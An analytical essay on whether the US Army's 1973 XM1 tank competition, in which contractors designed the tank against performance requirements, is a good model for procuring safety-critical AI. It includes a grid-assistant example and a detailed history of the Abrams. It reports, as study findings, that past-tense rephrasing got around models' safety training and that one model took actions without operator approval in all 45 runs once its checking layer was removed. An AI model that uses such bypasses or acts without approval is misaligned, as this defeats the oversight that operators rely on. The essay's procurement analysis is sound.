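# Contractor-designed and government-specified systems: whether the XM1 tank competition is a model for buying safety-critical AI

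## What a buyer can specify

A specification is the part of a purchase contract that sets out what the seller has to deliver. Procurement officials broadly divide its requirements into design specifications, which describe how to build the product, and performance specifications, which state what the product has to do and leave the design open. The choice between them determines who does the engineering and, to a large degree, who ends up understanding how the product works.

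In 1973 the US Army had Chrysler and General Motors compete with their own designs for a new tank, the XM1 (later the M1 Abrams), within a fixed cost ceiling and a set of performance requirements. "XM1 framework" is a later term for how the Army ran that programme, not the name of a rule or policy. The US government now buys frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time) from companies that also design their own products. The question is whether the tank competition is a good model for buying AI for safety-critical use, and what a buyer loses when it cannot specify the internal workings that keep the system safe.

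*209.270-2 Definitions*, a US defence procurement rule, defines a critical safety item in military aviation as a part whose failure, malfunction or absence could wreck the aircraft, put people at unacceptable risk of injury or death, or shut down an engine without a command. Without the references to aircraft, the definition also works for AI. A system is safety-critical if its failure, malfunction or absence could injure or kill people or do serious damage. Absence matters because people come to rely on tools and can be harmed when those tools become unavailable. The label also depends on use, so a model that is not safety-critical when it drafts memos may well be when it advises a power-grid operator.

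### Two kinds of requirement

The Defense Standardization Program, the Pentagon's standards office, defines a performance specification as one that states the required results and the criteria for verifying them, without prescribing methods. In its engine example, a buyer may require a particular fuel because the engine has to work with the existing fuel supply, but requiring particular materials would be starting to design the engine.

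For a tank, "the front armour must stop this shell, fired from this distance" is a performance requirement, while "the front armour must be steel of this grade and thickness" is a design requirement. For an AI system, a performance requirement might be that it refuse at least 99% of requests for help with building a weapon, on a test set the seller has never seen. A design requirement might be that every request pass through a particular filter before it reaches the model.

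Actual contracts mix design and performance requirements. Design specifications are officially called "detail specifications", and according to CIE Hub's *Detail Specification*, a reference entry based on the military standard, a document that contains both kinds of requirement counts as one. *Comparison of Performance and Detail Specification Content*, a table from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, lets a performance specification prohibit certain materials or parts where the government has safety concerns, and even require an item already in the military inventory as a component. So classifying individual requirements is more useful than classifying whole documents.

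The same table's line on reliability matters a good deal for AI. A performance specification sets a number, such as a minimum time between failures, and defines the conditions under which it must hold. A design specification often requires a design already known to be reliable. The buyer therefore gains confidence either by measuring the new system or by copying an old one that worked.

The Department of Defense's *Performance Specification Guide* records a Pentagon policy of stating requirements in performance terms whenever possible. The policy does not ban design requirements. When asked about suppliers who make simple parts from government drawings, the Defense Standardization Program agreed that such "build-to-print" requirements are the best approach for some items.

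A contract clause alone does not give a buyer control over a design. To have a second company make the product, the buyer needs a technical data package, which contains the drawings and specifications that company would work from. To prevent unwanted changes to the design, it needs configuration control, the authority to approve or refuse changes. If it trusts one component more than anything the seller might offer, it can supply that component for the contractor to build in, as government-furnished equipment. The buyer can do all of this and still hold a competition in which the sellers design everything else.

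### What keeps an AI system safe

Developers train an AI model on data rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) explains that developers run very large amounts of text, images or other data through a network of simple calculating units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units when the output is wrong. These strengths, called model weights, are the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. A large model has billions or trillions of them. Whoever holds the weights can run, study and alter the model.

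Customers rarely get a model on its own, because developers combine it with other software into a system. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A safety mechanism, meaning a part or property intended to prevent or limit harm, can therefore be in the model or in the software around it.

A model's internal safeguards come from training. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. They can teach the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests by having people rate its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. They can also write attacks meant to trick the model and train it to withstand them. The effects of this training are stored in the model's weights, mixed in with everything else it has learned.

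Around the model, safety looks more like ordinary engineering:

- Filters check what goes into the model and what comes out, and block harmful content.
- Monitors watch for signs of misuse or malfunction. Some read the model's written reasoning or its internal calculations, so they sit outside the model but depend on being able to see in.
- Limits on access and permissions restrict who can use the system and what it can touch. Keeping an AI system away from the open internet is one example.
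- A person approves important actions before the system carries them out.
- A means of shutting the system off stops it when the rest has failed.

None of these mechanisms is reliable alone. Bengio and colleagues cite a public effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, each of which made a model break its developer's policies. In one line of research, putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training. Some attacks also get past filters. Developers respond by layering the mechanisms, hoping that if an attack gets past one, another will stop it.

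### Four levels of safety requirement

A buyer who cares about safety can write requirements at four levels.

1. Results: what the system must do and must never do in use, with a test for each.
2. The developer's process: how the seller must work. The contract might require certain tests before delivery, prompt reports of faults, or a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
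3. Components around the model: the filters, monitors, permission limits, approval steps and off-switches that the system must have.
4. The inside of the model: what the training must contain, or what must be true of the weights.

Requirements on results are performance requirements, and requirements on the inside of the model are design requirements. A requirement on a component can be either. "The system must have a filter that catches 99% of these requests" is a performance requirement, because the seller chooses the filter, while "the system must use this filter" is a design requirement. A government that wrote its own filter could supply it as government-furnished equipment. Process requirements fit neither kind well, since they govern the seller's conduct, not the product.

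An engineer can use an armour plate's thickness and composition to estimate what it will stop, because the physics is understood, though someone still has to test the plate by firing at it. No known drawing or formula lets a buyer predict an AI model's behaviour in this way, so a requirement on the model's internals is not equivalent to a blueprint. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. They also report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, whereas systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Some researchers are trying to prove safety properties mathematically, but so far their proofs do not scale to large models, and they assume that conditions in use will match conditions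 in testing.

The weights are an unusual technical data package. They are better than drawings for making copies, because a copy of the weights is the same model, but they are nearly useless for understanding the product. A buyer could own every weight and still be unable to tell from them whether the model will refuse a given dangerous request.

Specifying the inside can still be useful. A buyer could require the developer to keep a field of dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Such filtering does limit some harmful capabilities, though it seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. But this requirement governs how the system is made more than how it works inside, so the buyer can check that the developer followed it but must still test the result. AI buyers therefore lack both of the old sources of confidence, since no interior design is already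 known to be reliable and the numbers that would replace one are hard to get.

### A grid assistant at each level

Suppose an electricity company wants an AI assistant for its control room. The assistant reads measurements from the network and recommends actions, such as taking a line out of service or shifting power to another route. A human operator decides whether to follow each recommendation. Such an assistant is plausible. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine-learning tools that could give ERCOT's operators real-time recommendations.

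There is a reason to leave the decision to a human operator. In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), with partners in five other countries, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance on AI in power grids, water plants and similar facilities. It says that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. An assistant that only makes recommendations follows this advice, at least formally. But people tend to trust automated advice more than they should, and an operator in an emergency has little time to question it, so it seems right to treat the assistant as safety-critical.

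The company can specify results by requiring that every recommended action keep the grid within its physical limits. The review *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) lists several such requirements, including voltage limits, equipment heat limits, and physically feasible power flows. These are good requirements because a simulator can check them. It is harder to specify how often the assistant may be wrong. In the joint guidance's made-up example of an AI tool that predicts generator failures, the agencies ask for 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but only that false alarms be "rare". It is probably typical to put numbers on the business goals but not on a safety requirement like this one.

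CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to test AI on separate infrastructure before using it with live equipment, and to demand that vendors disclose how their products use AI and where the models run. The agencies also want vendors to tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice. Whether a buyer gets such terms depends on its size. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study, found that smaller utilities often lack the bargaining power to have a provider adjust its product. Public buyers do not always get better terms. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026), Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate, and found that only 5.3% dealt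 with transparency.

The company can be most exact about the components around the model. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant of roughly this kind for a simulation of the Greek transmission network. Its language model can only propose actions. A separate layer of ordinary software checks each proposal, runs only tools on an approved list, stops the model after a set number of steps, and holds back any action with outside effects until the operator approves it. The layer also fills in every number the operator sees, using the simulator's output and never the model's. The researchers tested four language models in 1,416 runs, some with deliberately hostile inputs, and the rules held every time. When they removed the layer, the same model went ahead without permission in all 45 runs that called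 for approval.

So a buyer can write a requirement like this as a design specification, down to the individual check, without knowing how the model works inside, and can keep it when the model changes. The layer enforces procedure, so an operator can still follow the rules and approve bad advice. In a separate set of 590 runs with the researchers' main model, the rules again held every time, but the assistant failed at the task about one time in sixteen. The off-switch is a safeguard against such failures. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that the operator, not the vendor, control when AI features are on, and that the plant be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control.

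The company could also require the developer to train the model specifically for grid work. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes training a general-purpose language model to propose which lines to open when a utility cuts power to lower the risk of wildfire. The model was also trained to write its proposals in a restricted format, so that existing grid-analysis software could check each one before anyone acted on it. A company could copy that training into its contract word for word. But if the contract also said that the model must never propose opening the line that feeds the hospital, the company could not confirm this by inspecting the model's weights. It would have to put that rule in the checking software, or test for it.

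## How the XM1 competition worked and what it produced

The US Army had failed twice to replace its M60 tank before it began the XM1. In August 1963 the United States and West Germany agreed to develop the MBT-70 together. By the end of 1969 they expected each tank to cost about $850,000 in 1969 dollars, and they gave up. The Army went on alone with a plainer version, the XM803, which it hoped to keep under $600,000. Congress cancelled the XM803 in December 1971 as too complicated and too expensive, and gave the Army $20 million to start again with competing prototypes. The main official account of these events is the Defense Systems Management College's *Lessons Learned M1 Abrams Tank System* (1983), which a small team wrote at the Army's request, largely from interviews with people who had worked on the programme.

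*Critical Considerations in the Acquisition of a New Main Battle Tank* (1976), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, attributes both failures mainly to cost. Major General Robert Baer, who managed the XM1 for the Army, said the first also failed because the two countries never agreed on which of the tank's characteristics mattered most. His remark appears in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Major Systems Acquisition Reform* (1977), the record of a September 1976 hearing on the XM1.

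The two tanks cancelled before the XM1, the MBT-70 and the XM803, don't fit well with the common account that the XM1 broke with a system in which the government did much of the design work and companies competed only to manufacture the result. General Motors led the American team on the MBT-70, and the Army gave it the contracts for both tanks before anyone had built one, according to *The First Chrysler Bail-Out*, a critical magazine article Richard Mendel wrote about ten years after the XM1 award. Under the usual method, as Mendel described it, a service spent years writing several hundred pages of requirements and specifications, contractors answered with detailed engineering designs, and the service picked the proposal that looked best. Each later change to the requirements meant another round of negotiation.

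Company engineers were designing tanks well before 1973. The government led by writing very detailed requirements, which probably settled much of the design in advance. For the XM1, the Army specified much less and paid two companies to each build a working tank before it chose between them.

### The reforms around it

The Army was following a wider trend in government purchasing as well as learning from its own failures. David Packard, as Deputy Secretary of Defense, had told the services to "fly before you buy", meaning to test a working prototype before committing to a weapon. The Defense Systems Management College lists his memorandum, under 1972, among the outside pressures on the tank programme. The Commission on Government Procurement, which Congress had created to review purchasing across the government, reported at the end of that year. Among other things, it recommended that agencies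 state the job they need done and have companies compete with different ways of doing it.

In 1976 the White House budget office issued OMB Circular A-109, which made that approach official policy for major systems. The Army had signed the XM1 contracts in June 1973, so the tank competition could not have been an application of the circular and was closer to a forerunner. The Pentagon did cite the circular at the end of the competition, when it postponed the award.

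### The ceiling and the bands

In February 1972 the Army gathered 22 officers and four civilians at Fort Knox to work out what the new tank had to do. In March the Chief of Staff told them that the first unit had to have the tank within six years. This deadline mostly ruled out components that were not already available or nearly so, which settled many of the technical decisions.

The Army also had to choose how long to pay for two designs. It could hire one company from the start, keep two until they had built and tested prototypes, or keep two through full development. According to the Defense Systems Management College, the Army rejected the first option because Congress wanted competing prototypes, and the third because of the extra development cost. The winner would therefore have no competitor after the prototype stage, including for the first production contracts.

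On 18 January 1973 the Deputy Secretary of Defense approved the programme with an absolute ceiling of $507,790 per tank in 1972 dollars. The ceiling applied to the average hardware cost of 3,312 tanks, built at 30 a month. The government would supply equipment worth $57,790 per tank, which left $450,000 for the company's manufacturing and its engineering support for production. If the cost seemed likely to exceed the ceiling, the Army was to look for savings in the design or performance.

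The companies could make their own trade-offs within performance bands set by the Army, but they needed approval from the Department of the Army to go below the stated minimum. They could not make trade-offs on the tank's weight, width, reliability or durability. The tank had to average 320 miles between failures. Its power train, meaning the engine, transmission and final drive, had to have a 50 percent chance of running 4,000 miles before any major component needed replacement or overhaul. Each company also had to offer a real improvement on the M60 series and accept responsibility for the whole system, including making the parts work together.

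The Army sent its request for proposals to General Motors, Ford and Chrysler on 23 January 1973. Ford did not bid, and the other two got contracts in June.

Accounts differ on how much freedom the Army gave the two companies. According to Mendel, it fixed the tank's size, weight and reliability but otherwise set "essentially no performance requirements" and just ranked 16 categories, among them speed, gun accuracy and crew survivability. Lou Felder, who managed Chrysler's tank project, remembered the Army telling the companies that they were the experts and should build the best tank they could for the money. The Defense Systems Management College describes tighter requirements, including a range of 275 to 325 miles without refuelling and acceleration from 0 to 20 miles an hour in six to nine seconds. Mendel seems to have exaggerated, but these requirements were still very different from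 several hundred pages of specifications. They also set how the tank had to perform, not how it had to be built. The companies could meet the acceleration requirement with any engine they chose, and GM used a diesel while Chrysler used a gas turbine, a type of engine better known from aircraft.

The ceiling was supposed to discipline the bidders, but the Army had based it partly on cost studies by two of them, GM and Chrysler. Both companies expected to compete for the work, and as the Defense Systems Management College pointed out, neither could risk frightening the Army with a high estimate.

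To stay under the cost ceiling, the programme gave up an auxiliary power unit and some of the tank's equipment for diagnosing its own faults. The Army also saved development money by cutting back reliability tests of individual components and postponing work on some components. These economies removed some of the chances to find a bad part before it was inside a tank, though they look sensible for a programme with a tight budget.

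### Three months of tests

The companies and the Army had 34 months to design, build and test the prototypes. In February 1976 each company gave the Army a hull and turret to shoot at, a chassis with a dummy turret for driving tests, and one complete tank. The tests lasted until May. In total, the Army drove the two designs 24,600 miles and fired 6,350 rounds from their main guns.

Soldiers then drove and fired the two prototypes alongside two M60A1s, the tank in service at the time, at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland from 7 to 30 April. Two crews trained on one prototype and the M60A1, two on the other prototype and the M60A1, and two on all three types. This reduced the risk of crediting a tank for its crew's skill. Programme staff also gave the two companies the same time, information and instructions, and kept their test papers separate.

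The Army's independent test agency concluded that both tanks were effective enough for that stage of development. The engineering tests indicated only that both had the potential to meet all of the Army's requirements. The Army had one complete tank from each company and three months to test it, which was enough to compare the two designs on speed, gunnery and protection, but not to learn much about how either would wear.

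Sources disagree about which tank was better. Mendel wrote that GM had beaten Chrysler in the trials, and the usual account credits GM's tank with better armour protection, fire control and turret stabilisation. Witnesses told a two-member panel of the House Armed Services Committee that the evaluation had produced a clear winner, but the panel's report, which the Senate Committee on Government Operations printed with its hearing, did not name it. The Defense Systems Management College, however, called the two original proposals "essentially equal in the technical aspects" and added that the evaluators found GM's costs lower and more realistic.

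These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If two tanks are nearly equal but one is cheaper and has a more believable price, the overall evaluation can still have a clear winner. Mendel's and the college's accounts of the trials themselves are harder to reconcile, and each had a reason to favour its version. Mendel was arguing that the better tank had lost because of politics, and the college's team had drawn heavily on people in the programme that built the winning tank.

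### The delay and the turbine

On 20 July 1976 the Army was ready to announce its choice. Its congressional liaison, a lieutenant colonel, had a stack of sealed letters for the members, and Mendel reported that General Motors was the winner named in them.

The same day, the Secretary of the Army, Martin Hoffmann, brought the decision to William Clements, the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Hoffmann wanted to name a contractor and then ask only that company to price other versions of the tank. Clements wanted both companies to price those versions while they were still competing. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, sided with Clements on 21 July and delayed the award by up to 120 days.

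Each company now had to submit a proposal for a turbine tank. It also had to price the diesel and turbine versions both with and without the changes needed to share parts with West Germany's new Leopard 2. One of these changes was a turret that could take either the existing 105 mm gun or a 120 mm gun. The evaluators had eight alternatives to compare, which the Defense Systems Management College called "very cumbersome".

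Clements had a decent argument. Officials told the Senate Committee on Government Operations that building the more flexible turret at the start would add about $3,000 per tank, while replacing the turret later would cost at least $150,000. Over 3,300 tanks, the difference is nearly half a billion dollars. Clements also said that he had been discussing such a turret with the Army since October 1975 and had expected to see prices for it in July. Once the Army had a single contractor, it would have had to negotiate the price of every change with a company that no longer risked losing the job. Clements presented the extra round as an application of A-109, which favoured keeping competition going.

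The House panel thought the delay was a mistake. The programme had been on schedule and within its cost limits, with low technical risk, but the panel said the risk was now unknown. Baer's office estimated that the changes would add between $800 million and $943 million to the cost. Baer also estimated that the new turret, fitted with the old gun, would make the tank 5 to 8% less effective in combat. Clements rejected that figure because it came from a computer model with doubtful assumptions. The Pentagon told the panel that it would not install the 120 mm gun until testing had proved it.

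Senator Lowell Weicker, who chaired the hearing and broadly supported the delay, raised perhaps the most awkward point. The reforms that favoured long competitions also forbade the government to force one contractor's subsystems on another, because doing so spoils the contest and leaves the buyer choosing an untested design on paper. GM had tested a diesel tank and now had to offer a turbine one. Clements answered that it was "a matter of degree" and that contractors are seldom happy.

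People also disagreed about the engines. The House panel reported that most people considered the diesel more mature, and that the turbine cost more to buy and burned more fuel but had more potential for development. Robert Parker, a senior Pentagon research official, told the senators that a group of experts had found both engines mature. But he said that a turbine in a very dirty environment was "the kind of things you worry about", and that more tests were under way. The two members of Congress who spoke in favor of the turbine at the hearing, Weicker and Representative Robert Giaimo, both came from Connecticut, where the turbine's manufacturer had its plant.

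Rumsfeld's reasons are still disputed. He wrote that sharing parts with Germany was "not the central issue", but the House panel concluded that it was. On 12 June he had met the German defence minister and then sent officials to negotiate at least a common engine and a common gun. The Germans insisted on their 120 mm gun. Both countries already had good diesels, so the turbine was the only thing the Americans could offer in return. The panel also found a letter of 7 June in which the State Department warned that the sale of American radar aircraft to Germany might suffer without progress on tanks. Mendel added another motive, rescuing Chrysler, which was in financial trouble. Edward Miller, the Army's assistant secretary for research and development, later called the decision political and said it in effect gave Chrysler the award.

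The sequence of dates supports the panel's explanation. The negotiations with Germany would account for the delay even if nobody in the Pentagon had cared about Chrysler's finances, though the decision did help Chrysler, the only company that already had a turbine.

Both companies then revised their bids for the development contract:

| | Before the delay | After the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chrysler | $221 million | $196 million |
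| General Motors | $208 million | $232 million |

Chrysler replaced expensive components with cheaper ones and got better prices from its subcontractors. GM had to fit a new engine and a new turret, and its price went up. Chrysler also had more at stake, because military sales brought in about 5% of its income, compared with 1% of GM's. The Defense Systems Management College called the final proposals close, but if the bid figures are right, GM's was 18% higher. On 12 November 1976 the Army announced that Chrysler had won.

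The lowest bid fell by $12 million, and the tank offered at that price could take a bigger gun, as Clements had wanted. But the government also changed its requirements after the tests were over. Contractors could choose their own engine until July, when a turbine proposal became compulsory. Nobody had driven GM's turbine tank, so the Army could not learn from the side-by-side trials how it would perform.

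### What broke

Chrysler built 11 pilot tanks, and from February 1978 to February 1979 the Army tested them much harder than it had tested the prototypes. They covered 98,500 miles, four times the distance covered in 1976. GAO's *Major Deficiencies Disclosed in Testing of the Army's XM-1 Tank* (1979) reported an average of 104.3 miles between failures in the soldiers' trials, against a goal of 272 at that stage. Army officials reanalyzed the data and raised the average to 145.

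Dirt was one of the main causes of failure. GAO traced engine failures to a poorly designed air filter and leaking seals, which let dirt in, and to an inadequate turbine wheel and faulty gearbox bearings. Some transmissions would not shift, and fuel filters clogged. Mud packed under the hull and threw the tracks off. It took months to discover that a badly calibrated gauge had led crews to fit the tracks too loosely.

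The Army's test agency judged that the tank's protection was better than the M60's but that the track problem reduced the benefit. Unlike armour, a track is not a safety mechanism, but a tank that has thrown one is stuck, possibly under fire. A buyer who specified only the armour would have missed this risk.

In April 1979 the agency declared the tank unsuitable for issue to troops until the Army had fixed the faults and confirmed the fixes by testing. The Pentagon's acquisition council recommended limited production that same month. GAO reported that the Army was in a hurry because it did not want to lose the favourable production options in its contract with Chrysler. The prices produced by the competition had become a reason to start production before the tank was ready.

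The tank did improve, averaging 299 miles between failures by October 1979, but GAO was unconvinced. Its *XM1 Tank's Reliability Is Still Uncertain* (1980) explained that the newer tests had been less comprehensive and less rigorous than the ones the tank had failed. In 1981, before the decision on full production, GAO testified that engine failures had become more frequent and that the power train had improved little in a year. The Pentagon authorised full production that September anyway. In December, GAO's *Large-Scale Production of the M1 Tank Should Be Delayed* (1981) repeated these doubts.

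By late 1982 the Defense Systems Management College could report these results against the Army's requirements:

| | Required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Average miles between failures in combat use | 320 | 351 |
| Chance of the power train lasting 4,000 miles | 50% | 48% |
| Track life, in miles | 2,000 | 1,056 |
| Hours of maintenance work per hour of operation | 1.25 or less | 1.18 |

The tank beat its reliability target, narrowly missed its power train target and fell far short of its track target. The power train result may make the tank look better than it was, since the Army suspended another power train test in October 1982 because engines were failing. The tank was still a great improvement on the Army's M60 series. The test agency concluded in November 1981 that its combination of firepower, agility and protection made it clearly superior.

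The 1976 competition was a poor way to find a flaw like the bad air filter, though it did not cause the flaw. Most of the problems appeared only when more tanks were driven farther, and by then there was no second company to turn to.

### What it cost and how long it took

The Chief of Staff had wanted the first unit equipped with the XM1 by 1978, but that happened in January 1981. The original plan put the decision on full production in April 1979, but it came in September 1981. The Defense Systems Management College concluded that the programme had met its production schedule, so it must have meant a revised one. Despite the delays, the Army had its first production tank in February 1980, less than seven years after it signed the contracts. The earlier MBT-70 and XM803 programmes had together taken eight years without putting a tank into service.

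The expected hardware cost of a tank rose 17% in 1972 dollars, from $507,800 to $595,600, although the college wrote 19%. The college attributed most of the increase to changes the government had ordered, such as the 120 mm gun, extra armour and protection against chemical weapons, and counted only about 5% as true growth.

Its own breakdown by component points instead to the power train, which went from 19.5% of the tank's cost to 38.1%, or from about $99,000 to about $227,000. The cost of the rest of the tank fell from about $409,000 to $369,000, perhaps partly because the later average covers 7,058 tanks rather than 3,312, and longer runs usually lower the average. But the power train's cost rose by more than the cost of the whole tank. The original estimate was made before anyone had chosen an engine, so at least some of the increase is probably the price of the turbine.

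With inflation included, the sums were much larger. GAO gave the Army's estimate in January 1980 as $10.9 billion for 7,058 tanks, or $1.55 million each including development. By 1982 the cost per tank on the same basis was $2.76 million. Inflation, which official forecasts had repeatedly underestimated, accounts for much of the increase.

During development, Chrysler and its main subcontractors submitted detailed cost reports every quarter, and every level of the Pentagon checked them. The contract offered a fee of up to $7 million for keeping the design within its cost target, and the Army paid $5 million of it before it knew what the tank would actually cost to build. The Defense Systems Management College said that nothing committed the contractor to sell at the price it had predicted, and that once the government had decided on production, the contractor "will disown his own predictions"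 and charge what the market would bear.

The government had foreseen this and tried to prevent it by having the competitors sign ceiling prices on options for the first two years of production while they were still competing. When the government used those options three years later, the prices turned out to be too low. The contractors tried every means to raise them, including claims against the original ceiling, and a long argument about how to adjust for inflation ended in a substantial increase.

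The ceiling also deferred some costs. Chrysler had made many design decisions to stay under it, and had to reverse them when production began because parts of the power train and the tracks did not last. The college called this a clear reversal of the earlier emphasis on a cheaper product. It is unsurprising that durability suffered, even though the rules barred trading it away, because durability is harder to check than cost at the time of the award.

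### The tank that General Motors did not build

Felder, whose tank had come second by Mendel's account, still thought that the first round of the competition was probably the best development effort in the Army's history. He may be right, but it is hard to say how much of the success came from letting companies design the tank. Compared with the MBT-70, the XM1 also had no foreign partner during its first design work, a fixed ceiling, a short deadline and a preference for proven components, any of which might have helped. The Army had also just lost two tank programs in a row, which must have made it more focused on getting this one right.

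The XM1 programme shows that the Army could get a complex and much better weapon without designing it, from companies that were free to make different choices about something as basic as the engine. It also shows that a careful side-by-side test can miss serious faults, and that a price offered in competition may not hold once the competition ends. A single programme cannot show how often any of this happens. That would require looking at other programmes, including ones that failed.

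It is also unclear whether the Army chose the right tank. GM's tank never went through the 1978 tests, so nobody knows how many miles it would have averaged between failures or whether its price would have held any better than Chrysler's. The closest thing to revisiting the choice was a back-up diesel engine for the Chrysler tank. GAO's *Matters Relating to the XM-1 Tank* (1980) reaffirmed earlier advice to start work on one if doubts about the turbine persisted, and Congress directed the Army to do so. GAO had noted that the Army showed "no enthusiasm" for the idea, and the Abrams still runs on the turbine.

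## What the Army kept under its own control in the XM1

Chrysler and General Motors could each choose an engine, but the armour came from a British government laboratory through the Army's own scientists, who also designed the compartment that separates the ammunition from the crew. The XM1 is therefore weak support for the view that a buyer can leave safety to the seller.

*Critical Technology Events in the Development of the Abrams Tank* (Chait, Lyons and Long, 2005) is the fullest account of who designed what. Chait, Lyons and Long were always likely to find that the Army's laboratories mattered, because the Army's senior science official requested the study, two of the three had held senior posts running Army laboratories, and only four of the roughly 60 people they contacted had worked for Chrysler or General Motors. British files support their main point about the armour, but give American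 scientists less credit than the study does.

### The armour

In 1963 a British government research centre at Chobham began looking for armour that could stop shaped charges, warheads that use an explosive to drive a jet of metal through steel. A team under Gilbert Harvey developed it within about a year. According to *Zarys historii brytyjskich pancerzy specjalnych* (Przeździecki, 2011), a Polish history based largely on British government files, the new armour was more than twice as good as the same weight of steel against shaped charges and about as good against solid shot. The British code-named it Burlington, and it later became known as Chobham armour.

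The details of the armor are still classified. Chait and colleagues describe it as steel over one or more layers of other materials, each of which acts on an incoming round in a different way. A designer can use it to save weight without losing protection, or to add protection without adding weight, but it takes up a lot of room.

Britain told the United States about its Burlington armour in January 1965, partly because better American tanks in Europe would help to defend Britain. After an American delegation visited that March, one member, a major from the Army's tank centre at Fort Knox, wrote that the research was very interesting but that the Army could not use it. Scientists at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory in Maryland at first doubted that the armour was new or that it worked. The British eventually convinced them, but not the officers who would have had to order a tank with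 it. Przeździecki quotes the journalist Orr Kelly, who blamed a failure of imagination, saying that the Americans knew tanks with four inches of armour and were not ready for one with two feet.

When the Army set up its task force for the new tank in February 1972, the members were advised to ignore any talk of a British breakthrough. So the British worked through an American liaison officer to arrange a visit that spring by the task force's chairman, Major General William Desobry. Kelly, who relied on Desobry's memories, wrote that the hosts brought up the armour almost by chance, after everything else had disappointed the general. The files Przeździecki found suggest that they had meant to show it to him all along. Desobry was deeply impressed and went home to argue for the armour.

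His task force reported in August 1972 that the new tank had to have the new armour, even if this added one to three years to development in a programme with a six-year deadline. According to the Defense Systems Management College, the task force had listed improved armour among the components it expected to be ready only in eight to ten years. It was willing to break its own rule about proven components to get better protection. Robert Cameron, an Army historian quoted in Defense Media Network's *U.S. Armor Developments*, called the armour "the only revolutionary thing" in the tank.

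Britain and the United States signed an agreement in December 1972, and the Americans had full information about the armour the next month. Britain did not agree to let General Motors and Chrysler see part of this information until May 1973, four months after the Army had asked them for proposals and a month before it signed their contracts. The companies must have planned much of their tanks before they knew how the armour worked. In July, representatives of both companies went to Britain and saw a test tank fitted with it.

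Even then the government kept some information from the companies. An American access list from early 1973 had 144 names, but only four people, all government officials, could see everything, including how to defeat the armour.

The Ballistic Research Laboratory adapted the armour for the XM1 and for mass production. Chait and colleagues write that American laboratories had been doing parallel work and that later improvements went far beyond the original ideas. Przeździecki is more sceptical. The British saw one American experimental armour around 1970 and judged it irrelevant to their own programme, and he suspects that the Americans later renamed the project partly to play down its origins. Since the laboratory's changes are still secret, outsiders can't determine how much of the final design was American. But the writers disagree only about how much credit each country's government laboratory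 deserves, and none of them attributes the invention to a company.

The government supplied the armour technology and much of the knowledge needed to use it, but each bidder still had to design a tank around it, because two feet of armour can't simply be bolted onto an existing shape. The British had planned to attach armour modules to a cast turret, whereas the Americans welded turrets from rolled plate with cavities to hold the armour. By April 1975 both General Motors and the laboratory were assembling modules, and Chait and colleagues say that the contractors and the laboratory kept refining the arrangement throughout development.

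### Ammunition, fire and the crew

Earlier American tanks carried their ammunition in the turret with nothing separating it from the crew, so a hit on one round could start a fire among them. The tank's extinguishers use halon gas, which puts out burning fuel but not burning propellant, because propellant carries its own oxygen. The best protection for the crew was therefore a door between them and the ammunition.

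Staff at the Ballistic Research Laboratory designed a separate compartment for the ammunition, according to Chait and colleagues. Automatic doors close it off from the crew but let the loader reach the rounds. If the ammunition explodes, panels in the compartment blow out and vent the blast away from the crew. The door seals took considerable effort to get right, and the researchers tested the air in the crew compartment during firing to see what was leaking through. To limit losses to one or two rounds instead of the whole load, they also developed warheads that were less sensitive to shock, put plastic shields between rounds to slow a detonation, and built a three-ton pendulum to measure how ammunition reacted to being struck.

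The evidence that the laboratory designed the compartment is an interview with three people who had worked there. Chait and colleagues name several organisations that helped with crew protection, including the Navy, the Energy Department's laboratories and three contractors, but not Chrysler or General Motors. They also don't say when the laboratory designed the compartment, or whether the Army ordered both bidders to use it. The Army may only have offered the design, and the companies may have willingly accepted it.

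The Army's part in the rest of the crew's protection varied:

- Its tank command in Michigan had started work on fire suppression in the late 1960s, after experience in Vietnam, and spent about $1 million a year on it for ten years. Much of this money went to companies and universities. The resulting sensors detect a fire within a few milliseconds.
- The tank's low, angular shape grew out of concept studies that the same command wrote in 1972 and 1973. Army engineers also worked out how to join and weld the hull plates. They can't have settled everything, because the two companies built different tanks.
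- Protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons came late. Congress asked in 1977 for a system to supply clean air to the crew compartments of armoured vehicles. The Army's version wasn't ready for the first M1, whose crews had to rely on masks supplied with filtered air.

The Army also created at least one hazard itself when it adopted the German 120 mm gun. The ammunition had cases designed to burn up in the gun, but Army tests found that some did not burn completely and that the cases were not strong enough. An Army arsenal and two suppliers solved the problem. The new rounds also required redesigned ammunition racks in the tank.

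In *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems*, Lyons, Chait and Long (2006) called the Army laboratories' expertise in armour and armaments "crucial to success" and credited industry with essential contributions to the power train, the suspension and manufacturing. The prime contractor made the parts work together, under the programme office's supervision.

The power train and tracks, the parts on this list left to industry, are also where the tank broke down in 1978, but I would not put much weight on that.

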